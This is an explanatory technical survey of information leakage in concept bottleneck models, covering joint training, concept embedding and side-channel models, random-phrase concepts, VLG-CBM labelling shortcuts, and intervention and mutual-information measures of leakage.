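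The majority vote makes it hard to see what joint training adds on CUB, because even an encoder trained only on concepts learns to recognise species. *Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, a research post on the Alignment Forum, describes a version of the experiment without the vote. This version kept 109 attributes, used the crowdworkers' separate labels for each photograph, and started from a pretrained Inception-v3 network.

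| Training | Species accuracy with predicted concepts | Species accuracy with all true concepts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | near 0% | 50% |
| Sequential | 40% | 30% |
| Joint | 70% | 15% |

Joint training added 30 points of accuracy but halved the accuracy the model could reach from the true concepts. The joint model's label predictor depended on information that the true concepts don't contain, so replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones removed that information. The independent model responded best to true concepts but was useless without them, because its label predictor overfitted the training labels. Its 50% figure is uncertain, because the post gives about 40% elsewhere.

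Leakage doesn't explain all of the fall from 70% to 15%. The crowdworkers' labels are noisy, and they look different from the soft scores that the label predictor learned to use. The sequential model also lost accuracy, probably in part because of the same mismatch. But the mismatch affects both models, so the much larger fall in the joint model still suggests leakage. As a separate check, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers directly on the true labels for each photograph, and the best classifier identified 37.5% of the species. They don't treat this as a strict limit, because a photograph can contain finer evidence about a concept than a yes or no, but the joint model's 70% is far above it.

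The post explored whether differences between models could be used to remove the hidden information. If two joint models each hid information in their own way, a label predictor that had to work with both encoders would be unable to use either code. To test this, the author trained two models separately and passed the concept scores of one to the label predictor of the other. Accuracy barely changed because the two models had learned to encode the extra information in much the same way, even though the layers that produce the concept scores had started from different random values.

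The two models' codes were less similar when only one model used dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, and when the models weighted the concept loss very differently. Models without pretraining did not share a code, which suggests that the common code comes from features the networks had already learned. But those models were also much less accurate, so pretraining wasn't the only difference. A small classifier could also tell which of two encoders had produced a set of scores at least 82% of the time, even when both had the same settings. Codes similar enough to be interchangeable can evidently still be easy to tell apart, which may be why training a label predictor on both encoders brought no benefit, since it could learn a separate response to each.

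The sequential model's label predictor became more accurate when it received a joint encoder's scores, although it had never trained on them. Some of the hidden information must therefore be in a form that a label predictor can use without learning a new code. For instance, the joint encoder might raise the scores for attributes that are typical of the species but absent from the photograph. If so, freezing the label predictor while the encoder trains would not prevent leakage.

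The concepts that changed most in the joint models, compared with the sequential model, were mainly low-entropy ones, which are nearly always absent or nearly always present. The true value of a concept that holds for 1% of photographs carries about 0.08 bits, against 1 bit for a concept that holds for half of them. A score that reflected only such a rare concept would be almost constant, which leaves plenty of room for other information. The strength of this relation varied a good deal between models, and a large change in a score is only indirect evidence of how much information the change carries. Still, the pattern suggests checking rare concepts first. High accuracy on them is little reassurance, because always answering "absent" would be nearly as accurate.

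### Concepts with room to spare

Some designs deliberately let the model use information beyond the labelled concepts, so that an incomplete concept set reduces accuracy less. Hybrid models do this by adding unlabelled units, but users then lose much of their ability to correct the model. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) found that correcting the concepts of hybrid models had little effect on their accuracy, presumably because the label predictor relied mostly on the unlabelled units.

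Their alternative, the concept embedding model, attaches the extra room to the named concepts. For each concept the encoder computes two vectors from the photograph. One, c⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, c⁻, represents it as absent. From the two together the model computes a probability p that the concept is present, then mixes them:

ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors, but the user sees only the probabilities. In one experiment on CUB with 28 concepts, each vector had 16 numbers, so the user saw 28 numbers and the label predictor received 448. Training optimizes the concept and label predictions together. To make the model respond to corrections, it also randomly replaces a concept's probability p with the concept's true value a quarter of the time.

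Concept embedding models matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary networks on the paper's five tasks. On a set of celebrity photographs with only six concepts, they were about five points more accurate than a network without concepts. Their accuracy also improved when the researchers supplied true concepts, and in most comparisons it improved more than that of plain CBMs.

In a plain CBM, setting "white wings" to 1 erases everything else the score contained, but in a concept embedding model, setting p to 1 passes on the whole of c⁺. The encoder has computed every number in c⁺ from the photograph. In the biopsy example, a clinician who corrected the tumour grade might therefore leave the hidden evidence of metastases intact. That would improve the recommendation, but the clinician would still have no way of knowing the evidence was there. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found that their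 models could withstand a few wrong corrections, and they suggest this is because even the wrong vector still carries information about the task.

The paper reports two other signs of this extra information. Photographs with the most similar vectors for "has white wings" tended to show birds of the same species, and a linear classifier could use the vectors for the 28 concepts to predict the other 84 with 94% accuracy. The paper presents both results as a strength and as evidence that the vectors capture meaningful content beyond their labels. The vectors probably do capture such content, but a "has white wings" vector that identifies the species is leaking by Parisini and colleagues' definitions.

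Later tests support the less favourable reading. Saralajew and colleagues trained concept embedding models on CUB with separate labels for each photograph, and the models predicted the right species 67.5% of the time. A linear probe given only the displayed probabilities reached 52.2% accuracy, while one given the vectors reached 68.6%. For a plain joint CBM, the gap between the model and the probe on its scores was only one percentage point. The researchers also blurred the part of the bird that each concept refers to, using models trained on majority-voted labels. The concept embedding model's probability for that concept fell by only 0.034 on average, a change that a user could easily miss, yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

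*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that a concept embedding model scored about twice as high as a plain CBM on the leakage measures devised by Parisini and colleagues, though this result comes from a single training run. Parisini and colleagues also found that concept embedding models leak substantially whatever their settings. If so, adjusting λ won't solve the problem in these models as long as their vectors can hold so much extra information.

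### Side channels

Hybrid and concept embedding models are both types of side-channel model. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, describe a side channel as any extra information, z, that the label predictor receives from the input besides the concepts, c. The prediction, p(y | c, z), then depends on both. The channel may be a few unlabelled units, a vector for each concept, or a choice among learned logical rules that the model makes separately for each input.

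Unlike leakage inside a score, a side channel is something the designer put there and can switch off. But a user who sees only the concepts misses the extra information in either case. In Debot and Marra's extreme example, a single side unit encodes the label directly and a linear label predictor copies it. Anyone can read the predictor's weights, but the concepts play no part in the prediction.

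To measure how much models rely on their side channels, Debot and Marra replaced z with a value that doesn't depend on the input and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. Models trained only for accuracy often changed their predictions, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts contained all the necessary information. Some of these models, including concept embedding models, had label predictors flexible enough to solve that task from the concepts alone, but they still used the side channel. Ordinary training doesn't favor the named concepts when another route works equally well.

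### When the label predictor is too simple

Other models in the same experiment had to rely heavily on the side channel to be accurate, because their label predictors could only add up weighted concepts. A misspecified label predictor is the last of Parisini and colleagues' causes of leakage, and it can cause leakage in a plain CBM with a complete concept set.

Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. The concepts determine the label, but no weighted sum of their true values can separate the two labels. Joint training could solve this by learning soft scores like the following and a label predictor that outputs 1 when the scores add up to more than 1.25.

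| Concepts present | Soft scores | Sum of scores | Prediction | Sum of true values | Prediction after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 (right) | 0 | 0 (right) |
| First only | 0.95, 0.45 | 1.40 | 1 (right) | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| Second only | 0.45, 0.95 | 1.40 | 1 (right) | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| Both | 0.55, 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 (right) | 2 | 1 (wrong) |

Every concept score rounds to the correct value, and the model predicts every label correctly. But if a user replaces the scores with the true concept values, the model gets three of the four cases wrong. Each score depends on both concepts because the encoder performs the part of the computation that the label predictor couldn't.

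No concept is missing here, so adding more would be the wrong fix. A more flexible label predictor would remove this reason for leakage, but it would be harder to understand. The weights of a linear predictor are easy to read, but in this example they would suggest that each concept makes the label more likely, which is false whenever the other concept is present.

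## Why meaningless concepts can predict as well as real ones

Most of the CBMs described so far needed people to label their concepts in thousands of images. A post-hoc CBM avoids most of that work. Its designers freeze the backbone and train only two added layers. The first is a concept layer, which computes each concept score as a weighted sum of the backbone's activations. The second is a label predictor, which is usually linear too.

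The concept layer still has to learn what each concept looks like. It can learn this from an auxiliary dataset, a separate collection of images that people have already annotated. Broden, a popular choice, has labels for colours, textures, objects and parts. The layer can learn "striped" from Broden's striped images and then score bird images for stripes.

The other source is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, which labels the task's own images. Label-free CBMs, for instance, use CLIP to measure how closely an image matches the concept's name. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) instead uses Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever a text prompt names. It counts a concept as present if the detector is confident enough about at least one box.

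A language model often writes the list of concepts too, and some of the concepts it suggests can't be seen in a photo. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) give examples from published concept lists for CUB, including "Loud, rasping voice" and "A Mohs hardness of 10", the hardness of diamond. The models that used these lists classified birds well, so it is unclear how much the concepts' names matter.

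### Random words

CLIP makes it easy to test meaningless concepts. It turns images and text into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings. The similarity between an image's embedding and the embedding of a concept's name can serve as the image's score for that concept. The name's embedding replaces the concept layer's weights, so a researcher can create a new concept by typing any words.

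In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) used phrases of one to five words, chosen at random from the English vocabulary, as concepts. With 512 of these phrases, their model identified the birds in CUB as accurately as with 512 attributes written by GPT-3. With only 64, accuracy dropped sharply, and phrases that combined colours with the word "wings" did better than random ones. They therefore looked for short lists of useful attributes, and found that 32 well-chosen ones could give accuracy similar to that of much larger sets on CUB.

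*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) makes a similar comparison on five datasets. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain small pictures of everyday things, in 10, 100 and 200 classes, and UCF-101 shows 101 human actions. The real concepts in this table came from a language model, and the last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that used CLIP's image embeddings directly.

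| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Real concepts | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| UCF-101 | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |

Real concepts beat meaningless ones by less than three percentage points on the three datasets of everyday things and by 13 on CUB, so meaning can matter, perhaps most when the classes differ only in fine details. But Yan and colleagues found no such gap on CUB with 512 phrases. The embeddings that Wang and Paschke used are also 512 numbers long, and there is a mathematical reason why concepts should not need meaning when there are as many of them as numbers in the embedding.

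### Recovering the activations from the scores

Suppose a backbone describes a photograph with only two activations, (2, 1). A concept layer with the random weights (1, 2) and (3, −1) produces two scores:

c₁ = 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and c₂ = 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5.

We can name these concepts "hooked beak" and "black wings", although the weights have nothing to do with either. The scores are two equations in two unknowns, so anyone who knows the weights can solve for the activations:

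a₁ = (c₁ + 2c₂) / 7 = 14 / 7 = 2, and a₂ = (3c₁ − c₂) / 7 = 7 / 7 = 1.

Suppose the original network measured how crow-like a bird is by a₁ − a₂, which is 1 here. A label predictor with a weight of −2/7 on "hooked beak" and 3/7 on "black wings" computes (−8 + 15) / 7, which is also 1, and it gives the same result as the original network on every photograph. Someone who read its weights would conclude that black wings count towards "crow" and a hooked beak counts against it. This conclusion is plausible but mistaken, because the model's scores for these concepts don't measure beaks or wings.

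Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) give a general version of this construction in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. It rests on three assumptions:

- The activations a lie in a flat m-dimensional part of the d-dimensional activation space. They can therefore be written as a = Uz, where z holds m coordinates and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one.
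- The original network's last step is linear. It multiplies the activations by a matrix W and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function.
- There are K random concepts, with K at least as large as m. Their weights, the rows of a matrix P, come from a normal distribution, and any function σ that the layer applies to the weighted sums is reversible.

The scores are then c = σ(Pa). Reversing σ gives Pa, which equals PUz. The matrix PU has K rows and m columns, and because P is random, its columns are linearly independent with probability 1. It therefore has a pseudoinverse, written (PU)†, which recovers z exactly even when there are more scores than unknowns. For M = PU, the formula is M† = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ. Multiplying z by U gives back the activations, and applying the original network's last step gives its original prediction:

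h(c) = softmax(W U (PU)† σ⁻¹(c)).

In the example, m, d and K are all 2, and the pseudoinverse is the ordinary inverse. When the scores are plain weighted sums, the three matrices multiply into one. A linear label predictor can therefore represent the whole construction without computing the activations separately, just as the crow predictor needed only two weights.

The first assumption determines how many concepts are enough. If every photograph's activations lay on the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1), "hooked beak" alone would identify them, because a score of 4 could only come from (2, 1) and a score of 8 only from (4, 2). Backbones have hundreds or thousands of activations, but these tend to vary together, so m may be far smaller than d.

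Real activations are more likely to lie near a curved surface than a flat one. For that case, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about when random projections preserve the distances between points. The number of projections needed grows in proportion to m but only with the logarithm of d. A linear label predictor might not be able to recover activations from a curved surface, so this part of the argument needs a flexible nonlinear one. It also assumes that such a surface exists, which is well supported for common image datasets but not certain.

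An earlier theorem by Srivastava and colleagues doesn't need the activations to be low-dimensional. It takes any linear classifier with weights w on the activations and asks how well a linear classifier on k random concepts can imitate it. The average squared error is at most

λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k is less than d, and 0 otherwise,

where λ is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most. On average, k random directions capture a fraction k/d of the squared length of w, so the bound falls in a straight line and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as activations. This fits the result of Yan and colleagues with 512 phrases, although phrases are only roughly like random directions.

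The bound is pessimistic for smaller numbers of concepts. With 64 concepts and 512 activations, it is only an eighth lower than with no concepts, yet Wang and Paschke's CBM reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 64 random phrases. The information that separates CIFAR-10's ten classes probably occupies far fewer than 512 dimensions, as Schmalwasser and colleagues' argument suggests.

They also tested the argument on CIFAR-100 with a CLIP backbone. They drew the concept layer's weights at random, froze them, and trained only a linear label predictor. As they added random concepts, accuracy approached that of the same backbone without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder trained to reconstruct the activations from the concept scores made smaller errors. They then trained ordinary post-hoc CBMs with concepts from Broden, the general-knowledge database ConceptNet, and GPT-3.5. These models did only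 marginally better than random concept layers of the same size. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, CUB and a synthetic dataset.

These experiments, like the one with random hyperplanes on handwritten digits, use concepts that are meaningless by design, so they don't prove that a CBM with real concepts ignores what the concepts mean. But they show that accuracy isn't evidence that the model uses those meanings, since it would score about as well either way. Wang and Paschke give an example in which a CBM with real concepts seems to use some of them as arbitrary directions. The concepts most active in its classification of a cat included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors".

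### Replacing the label predictor with a fixed rule

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested whether the concepts themselves are right by using Elements, a synthetic dataset in which every object, such as a red striped square, has a known shape, colour and texture. They trained the backbone on images with several objects. The post-hoc CBM then sorted images of single objects into 36 classes, so random guessing would be right 2.8% of the time.

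They compared two label predictors on the same concept scores. One was trained on the scores in the usual way. The other was a fixed rule, the one that best predicts the label from the true concepts. Like the label predictor of an independent CBM, it can't adapt to mistakes in the scores.

The experiments varied the data used to train the concept layer. In the first four rows of this table, the concept labels are correct but the images differ from those in the task. In the last four, the images come from the task but the labels contain errors.

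| How the concept layer learned | Concepts right on task images | Trained label predictor | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Abstract patterns with the concept | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 25% of labels wrong at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
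| Labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Labels from DINOv3, another vision model | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Labels from Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained label predictor was almost perfect for all eight models, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another. The fixed rule scored 0.21 on concepts learned from abstract patterns and 0.04 on VLG-CBM's concepts, barely above guessing.

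A trained label predictor can hide these failures because it only needs the scores to differ consistently between classes. If the "striped" score is always high for blue circles, whether or not they are striped, the label predictor can learn to use it to recognise blue circles. The fixed rule treats a high score as meaning "striped", as a user would, and gives the wrong answer.

Concept accuracy doesn't reliably reveal the failures either. VLG-CBM got 85% of the concepts right, more than the model trained on images where all the objects shared the concept, but the fixed rule did far worse with VLG-CBM's concepts. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts in these images. Most concepts are absent from any one object, so a model can get many of them right by rarely detecting anything, but a rule that depends on the concepts that are present will then fail. The model with 70% concept accuracy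 may have had the opposite problem. Its concept directions were almost identical to those learned from the task images (cosine similarity 0.97, where 1 means the same direction). It most likely ranked the images correctly but put the cut-off between "present" and "absent" in the wrong place.

Cosine similarity failed to separate a good set of concepts from a bad one when the models had learned from imperfect labels. It was 0.02 both for the model trained with random label errors, which got 98% of the concepts right, and for VLG-CBM.

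### Different images and systematic mistakes

The concepts learned from abstract patterns failed because of covariate shift. "Striped" means the same thing in both sets of images, but striped patterns and striped squares produce different activations, so a boundary that correctly classifies one set may misclassify the other. The concept layer was 98% accurate on the patterns it had learned from, so testing it on that dataset would not have revealed the failure.

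Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no concept labels for the task images. They train a classifier to tell from the activations whether an image comes from the auxiliary dataset or the task dataset. If ε is the classifier's error rate, they estimate the difference between the datasets as 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier guesses at random and 2 when it makes no mistakes. A theorem about learning across datasets bounds the concept error on the task images by the sum of the concept error on the auxiliary images, half this difference, and terms that the paper treats as constant or negligible.

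On Elements, the estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the change in concept accuracy between datasets. The correlation was above 0.85 in a test with CUB and Broden, but this is weaker evidence because the test involved only two datasets. A developer can use the estimate to check whether Broden is a poor guide to their images, but not to find out which concepts are affected.

Using a vision-language model to label the task's own images avoids this problem, but these models make mistakes, which do more harm when they follow a pattern. Suppose 50 of a dataset's 100 photographs show water, and 10 of those 50 show a boat. A model that labels every water scene "boat" makes 40 mistakes, all on photographs of water. The concept layer will learn to detect water because the "boat" labels match the water scenes, and adding more photographs of the same kind would only reinforce this.

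If a quarter of the true labels were flipped at random instead, 75% of the photographs with boats would have the label "boat", and so would 25% of the others. The best prediction from the image is then a score of 0.75 when there is a boat and 0.25 when there isn't, and rounding gives the right answer in both cases. In the fifth row of the table, the concept layer matched only 75% of the faulty labels it was trained on, but 98% of the true ones.

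The paper states the condition in terms of the slope of the true concept loss once training on the faulty labels has finished. For labels c̃, true concepts c and activations f(x), the slope is proportional to the average of

(c̃(x) − c(x)) f(x).

If the average is zero, training on the true labels would change nothing. This happens when the labels are right or when their errors are not systematically related to the activations. In the boat example, an activation could be 1 when there is water and 0 otherwise. Each of the 40 mistakes would then add 1 to the sum, so the average over 100 photographs would be 0.4, and training on the true labels would have made the concept layer rely less on water.

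On both Elements and CUB, the mistakes of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO correlated significantly with the backbone's activations. The average correlation on Elements was lowest for Grounding DINO, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. The paper ranks Grounding DINO best on this criterion, even though the fixed rule performed worst with its concepts. The three figures are too close to support a strong preference, and a correlation does not measure how many labels are wrong.

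Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts of the task's images as well as possible. This definition ignores the label predictor, so it is narrower than asking whether an explanation correctly reports what the model used. It also allows a concept to be unfaithful without any leakage. For example, a "striped" score that is wrong for a random third of images misleads the user but contains no extra information about the label. Similarly, one leakage measure is zero by definition for the fixed rule, however bad the concepts are, because the rule never learned from the scores.

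The concept layer trained on the task's own images made no concept errors, but it scored 0.56 on the same leakage measure when its label predictor was trained, higher than any of the three layers that learned from other images. A second leakage measure was close to zero for all four, so how much these models leaked is uncertain.

### How good are the labels on photographs?

Elements consists of geometric shapes on a white background, which is unlike most of what vision-language models learn from. Debole and colleagues compared such models with human annotators on three more datasets, Shapes3d, CelebA and CUB. Shapes3d is also synthetic, and its task is to spot a red pill-shaped object. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity is labelled male or female from attributes such as hair colour. Every model used the same list of concepts as the human annotators, so differences in the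 choice of concepts can't explain the results.

The quality of the labels varied widely across datasets. On CUB, when Grounding DINO labelled a concept as present, the label was correct 97% of the time on average, and it found 90% of the concepts that were present. On CelebA these figures were 56% and 54%. On Shapes3d, where the concepts are as simple as "red wall", no model was correct more than about a third of the time when it labelled a concept as present.

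Poor concepts often made little difference to how well a model predicted labels. On Shapes3d, a CBM trained on human labels had an F1 score of 0.99 for the task, where 1 is perfect, and an AUC of 0.99 for its concepts. A label-free CBM scored 0.96 on the task, but its concepts had an AUC of 0.31. Guessing would give 0.5, so the model's concept scores tended to be higher when a concept was absent. A label predictor can correct for this by giving the score a negative weight, but a user who takes a high score to mean that the concept is present will be misled.

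On CelebA, the CBM trained on human labels had the most accurate concepts of the five models, with an AUC of 0.75, but tied for the lowest task score, 0.95. The label-free CBM had the highest task score, 0.99, but its concepts had an AUC of 0.41. VLG-CBM's concepts were more accurate on CUB, with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.91 for the CBM trained on human labels. Debole and colleagues credit this improvement to Grounding DINO's accurate labels.

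They also measured leakage as how much better the learned concepts predict the label than the true concepts do. Across 75 trained models, more accurate models tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.64. This isn't strong evidence that leakage caused the accuracy, because a model whose concepts predict the label badly will score low on this measure almost automatically. The correlation also appeared within only one of the three datasets, CUB, where it was 0.97.

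### "Bird pizza"

Srivastava and colleagues designed VLG-CBM with leakage in mind. They reasoned from their theorem that comparisons between CBMs are fair only if the models use the same small number of concepts. Random concepts shouldn't do well when each class can use an average of only five. Under that limit, VLG-CBM beat the earlier methods by at least four percentage points on five benchmarks.

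*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing every concept name in VLG-CBM's list for CUB with "bird" followed by a random word, such as "bird pizza", and keeping the rest of the method the same. Without "bird", the detector might have found nothing. The model came close to the original network's 76.7% accuracy while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

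Recovering the activations takes many scores, so it can't explain this. The cause was the way VLG-CBM labels its training images. A language model lists concepts for each species, and the detector then checks for each concept only in photographs of the species it was listed for. The method marks the concept as absent in all other photographs. This saves a lot of computation, and it seems harmless if one assumes that the language model's lists are complete.

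Suppose "bird pizza" is on the list for crows and no other species, and the detector, when given that phrase, draws a box around the bird in most crow photographs. The training labels then mark bird pizza as present in most photographs of crows and absent from all others. A concept layer that learns these labels learns to recognise crows. The label predictor can then identify the species from the bird pizza score alone, and the model's explanation is that the photograph contains bird pizza.

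A concept with a sensible name can also encode the species. If "glossy black feathers" is on the list for crows but not for blackbirds, the concept layer will learn that blackbirds lack them. The explanation looks plausible, so a user is much less likely to notice that the score means "crow". Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 wouldn't help, because the labels themselves encode the species. CUB's majority vote has a related but weaker effect, because each attribute applies to at least ten species.

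De Santis and colleagues then had the detector look for every concept in every photograph. Accuracy fell substantially for both real and random names, and models with more concepts were again more accurate. Real names now did slightly better than random ones when the model could use only a few concepts. The researchers estimate that checking every concept in every image would take about 300 days on a single graphics processor for ImageNet, a dataset with 1.3 million training images.

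This may also partly explain why VLG-CBM did well on CUB in Debole and colleagues' study. A detector that considers only the concepts already assigned to a species can more easily match majority-voted labels. When De Santis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label CUB photographs one at a time, without telling it the species, it agreed with the crowdworkers' original labels only 74% of the time, though crowdworker errors probably account for some of the disagreement.

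### Counting the concepts behind a decision

The limit of five concepts per class is a limit on what Srivastava and colleagues call the number of effective concepts, or NEC. A linear label predictor has one weight for every pair of concept and class. NEC is the average number of weights per class that aren't zero:

NEC = (number of non-zero weights) / (number of classes).

To lower the NEC, developers add a training penalty that pushes small weights to exactly zero. They can then compare different CBMs at the same NEC.

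De Santis and colleagues point out that NEC also limits how many concepts the whole model can use. With three classes and an NEC of 5, the model can use at most 15. That may be too few for a class whose members look very different, such as pineapples, which might be peeled or still growing in a field. They propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead, which counts concepts separately for each image. A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. To calculate NCC, they add up the contributions from largest to smallest, count how many concepts it takes to reach a chosen share of the total (they use 95%), and average that count over images and classes. At 100%, NCC is the same as NEC.

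For example, their own model correctly identified a great grey shrike with contributions of 4.64 from "black mask across eyes", 1.75 from "gray body with white underparts", 1.60 from "white wingbars on gray wings", and 0.30 and 0.23 from two other concepts. If the remaining concepts contributed nothing, the total is 8.52. The first three concepts make up 94% of it and the first four 97%, so this decision counts as using four concepts.

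Limiting the number of concepts makes it harder to recover the activations. In the two-activation example, the label predictor needed both scores to match the original network. With 512 activations, five random concepts capture on average about 1% of the squared length of a classifier's weights. The limit also helps users, because nobody can check an explanation with hundreds of parts.

Wang and Paschke's concept flow model replaces the single list of concepts with a decision tree. Each branching point has its own short list, so a prediction uses only the concepts along one path. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary CBM with random phrases had an NEC of 57 and was 89.2% accurate. The tree with random phrases had an NEC of 7 and was 76.5% accurate, while the tree with real concepts reached 91.6%. Real concepts therefore had an advantage of 15 points in the tree, compared with about two in the ordinary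 CBM. But even in the tree, random phrases scored far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

One reason is that training can select, from hundreds of random concepts, the few that happen to separate the classes best, and a longer list provides more candidates. De Santis and colleagues found the same pattern in their model, which derives its concepts from the backbone's activations and uses GPT-4.1 to name them and label examples. On CUB, real names were clearly more accurate than random ones at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were similarly accurate from about 10 upwards. Even at low NCC, random names did much better than guessing, and the researchers conclude that controlling NCC is not enough to eliminate leakage.

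NEC and NCC also count concepts without measuring how much information each one carries. VLG-CBM needed only one or two meaningless concepts because the model had already learned scores that each recognised a species. In the CBM whose only concept was "black wings", the single score identified all four species, so the model would have an NEC of 1, the lowest value possible for a model that uses at least one concept for every class.

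## Measuring leakage when accuracy cannot reveal it

Parisini and colleagues trained two concept bottleneck models on 3dshapes, a collection of computer-generated room scenes. Both models have concept and task accuracies of 1.000. But when the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model's task accuracy stayed at 1.000 and the other's fell to 0.326.

The second model's concept scores already rounded to the true values, so correcting them only turned a score such as 0.93 into 1 or 0.08 into 0. The model's predictions depended on the decimals that this removed. Those decimals weren't necessary for the task, since a classifier trained on the true concepts also reached 1.000. A second pair of models, trained on a small numerical problem called TabularToy, also had almost equal concept and task accuracies but responded differently to corrections. Concept and task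 accuracy can't distinguish such models, so researchers have looked for other measures.

### Correcting every concept

One option is to turn the correction itself into a measure. Parisini and colleagues' intervention score is based on the change in task accuracy when true values replace all the predicted concepts:

accuracy of f(c) − accuracy of f(g(x)).

For the two 3dshapes models, this change is 0 and −0.674.

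If replacing the concept scores with the true concepts lowers the label predictor's accuracy, that is evidence of leakage. The replacement should only remove mistakes, so if accuracy drops, the scores must have carried information about the label that the true values lack.

This argument holds only if the label predictor treats a 1 much as it treats a score close to 1. A label predictor that has only received scores between 0.2 and 0.8 might make mistakes at 0 and 1 even if nothing has leaked. Errors in the "true" concepts can also lower accuracy. 3dshapes avoids this second problem because a program generated its images from known concept values.

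A good result is much weaker evidence that a model has no leakage. Correcting every concept overwrites all the scores, including any information hidden in them, so it tests the label predictor only on true concept values. A model might predict well from those values and still use leaked information when nobody intervenes. Fixing wrong concepts can also raise accuracy by more than losing the hidden information lowers it.

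An experiment in *Measuring What Matters* separates these two effects. Its models classify pictures of fictional robots as "Glorps" or "Drents" from their body parts. A program draws the robots and assigns the labels by a known rule, so the researchers know the true value of every concept. They first replaced the model's concept predictions with the true values. Then they repeated the interventions on the same robots and concepts, but used the model's own predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept is predicted to be present or absent, so it should not affect a model that uses only the concepts.

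The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots the researchers intervened on. The probabilistic CBM represents each concept as a probability distribution instead of a single number.

| Concepts used in training | Model | Own predictions, rounded | True values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in the labelling rule | Plain CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| Those in the labelling rule | Concept embedding model | −16.4 | +18.0 |
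| Those in the labelling rule | Probabilistic CBM | −15.3 | +3.2 |
| Labelled by CLIP | Label-free CBM | −11.3 | −14.7 |
| Labelled by CLIP | Concept embedding model | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| Labelled by CLIP | Probabilistic CBM | −13.8 | −9.7 |

With concepts from the labelling rule, the concept embedding model gained 18 points when given true values but lost 16 when given its own answers back. Correcting the concepts must therefore have added about 34 points, enough to hide the loss and make the result with true values look clean. Unfamiliar inputs probably don't explain the loss, because this model and the probabilistic CBM were both trained with corrected concepts. The plain CBM lost nothing, as expected, because its label predictor learned from true concept values.

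When CLIP had labelled the concepts, using true concept values lowered accuracy by roughly as much as rounding the models' own answers did. The paper attributes this to leakage and reports the same drop on two real datasets. Rounding is also an easy test to run, because it requires no true concept labels.

Neither kind of intervention fully tests a concept embedding model. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that their intervention score fails for these models. Information hidden in the models' vectors can remain after a correction and keep accuracy high.

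### Counting the extra bits

Interventions reveal leakage through its effects. Parisini and colleagues also measure the information in the scores directly, with one number for each of their two forms of leakage. In essence, the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

CTLᵢ = I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y),

where Ĉᵢ is the learned concept, Cᵢ is the true one and Y is the label. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts i and j is

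ICLᵢⱼ = I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

Averaging the first over all concepts and the second over all pairs of concepts gives two scores for the whole model. Espinosa Zarlenga uses the same comparison to define task leakage.

A measure of leakage must subtract the information that the true concept provides about the class. A score for "black wings" should help identify crows, because black wings do, so only the information the score provides beyond that counts as leakage.

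Suppose a CBM has to decide whether a bird is migratory, and its only concept is "black wings". Of 1,800 photographs, half show migratory birds. The encoder produces four different scores:

| Black wings | Score | Photographs | Migratory | Not migratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 0.95 | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| Present | 0.70 | 200 | 10 | 190 |
| Absent | 0.30 | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Absent | 0.05 | 700 | 35 | 665 |

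Every score rounds to the correct value, so concept accuracy is 100%. The true concept matches the label in 1,350 photographs, or 75%. But anyone who knows the four scores can label 95% of the photographs correctly by answering "migratory" for 0.95 and 0.30 and "not migratory" for 0.70 and 0.05.

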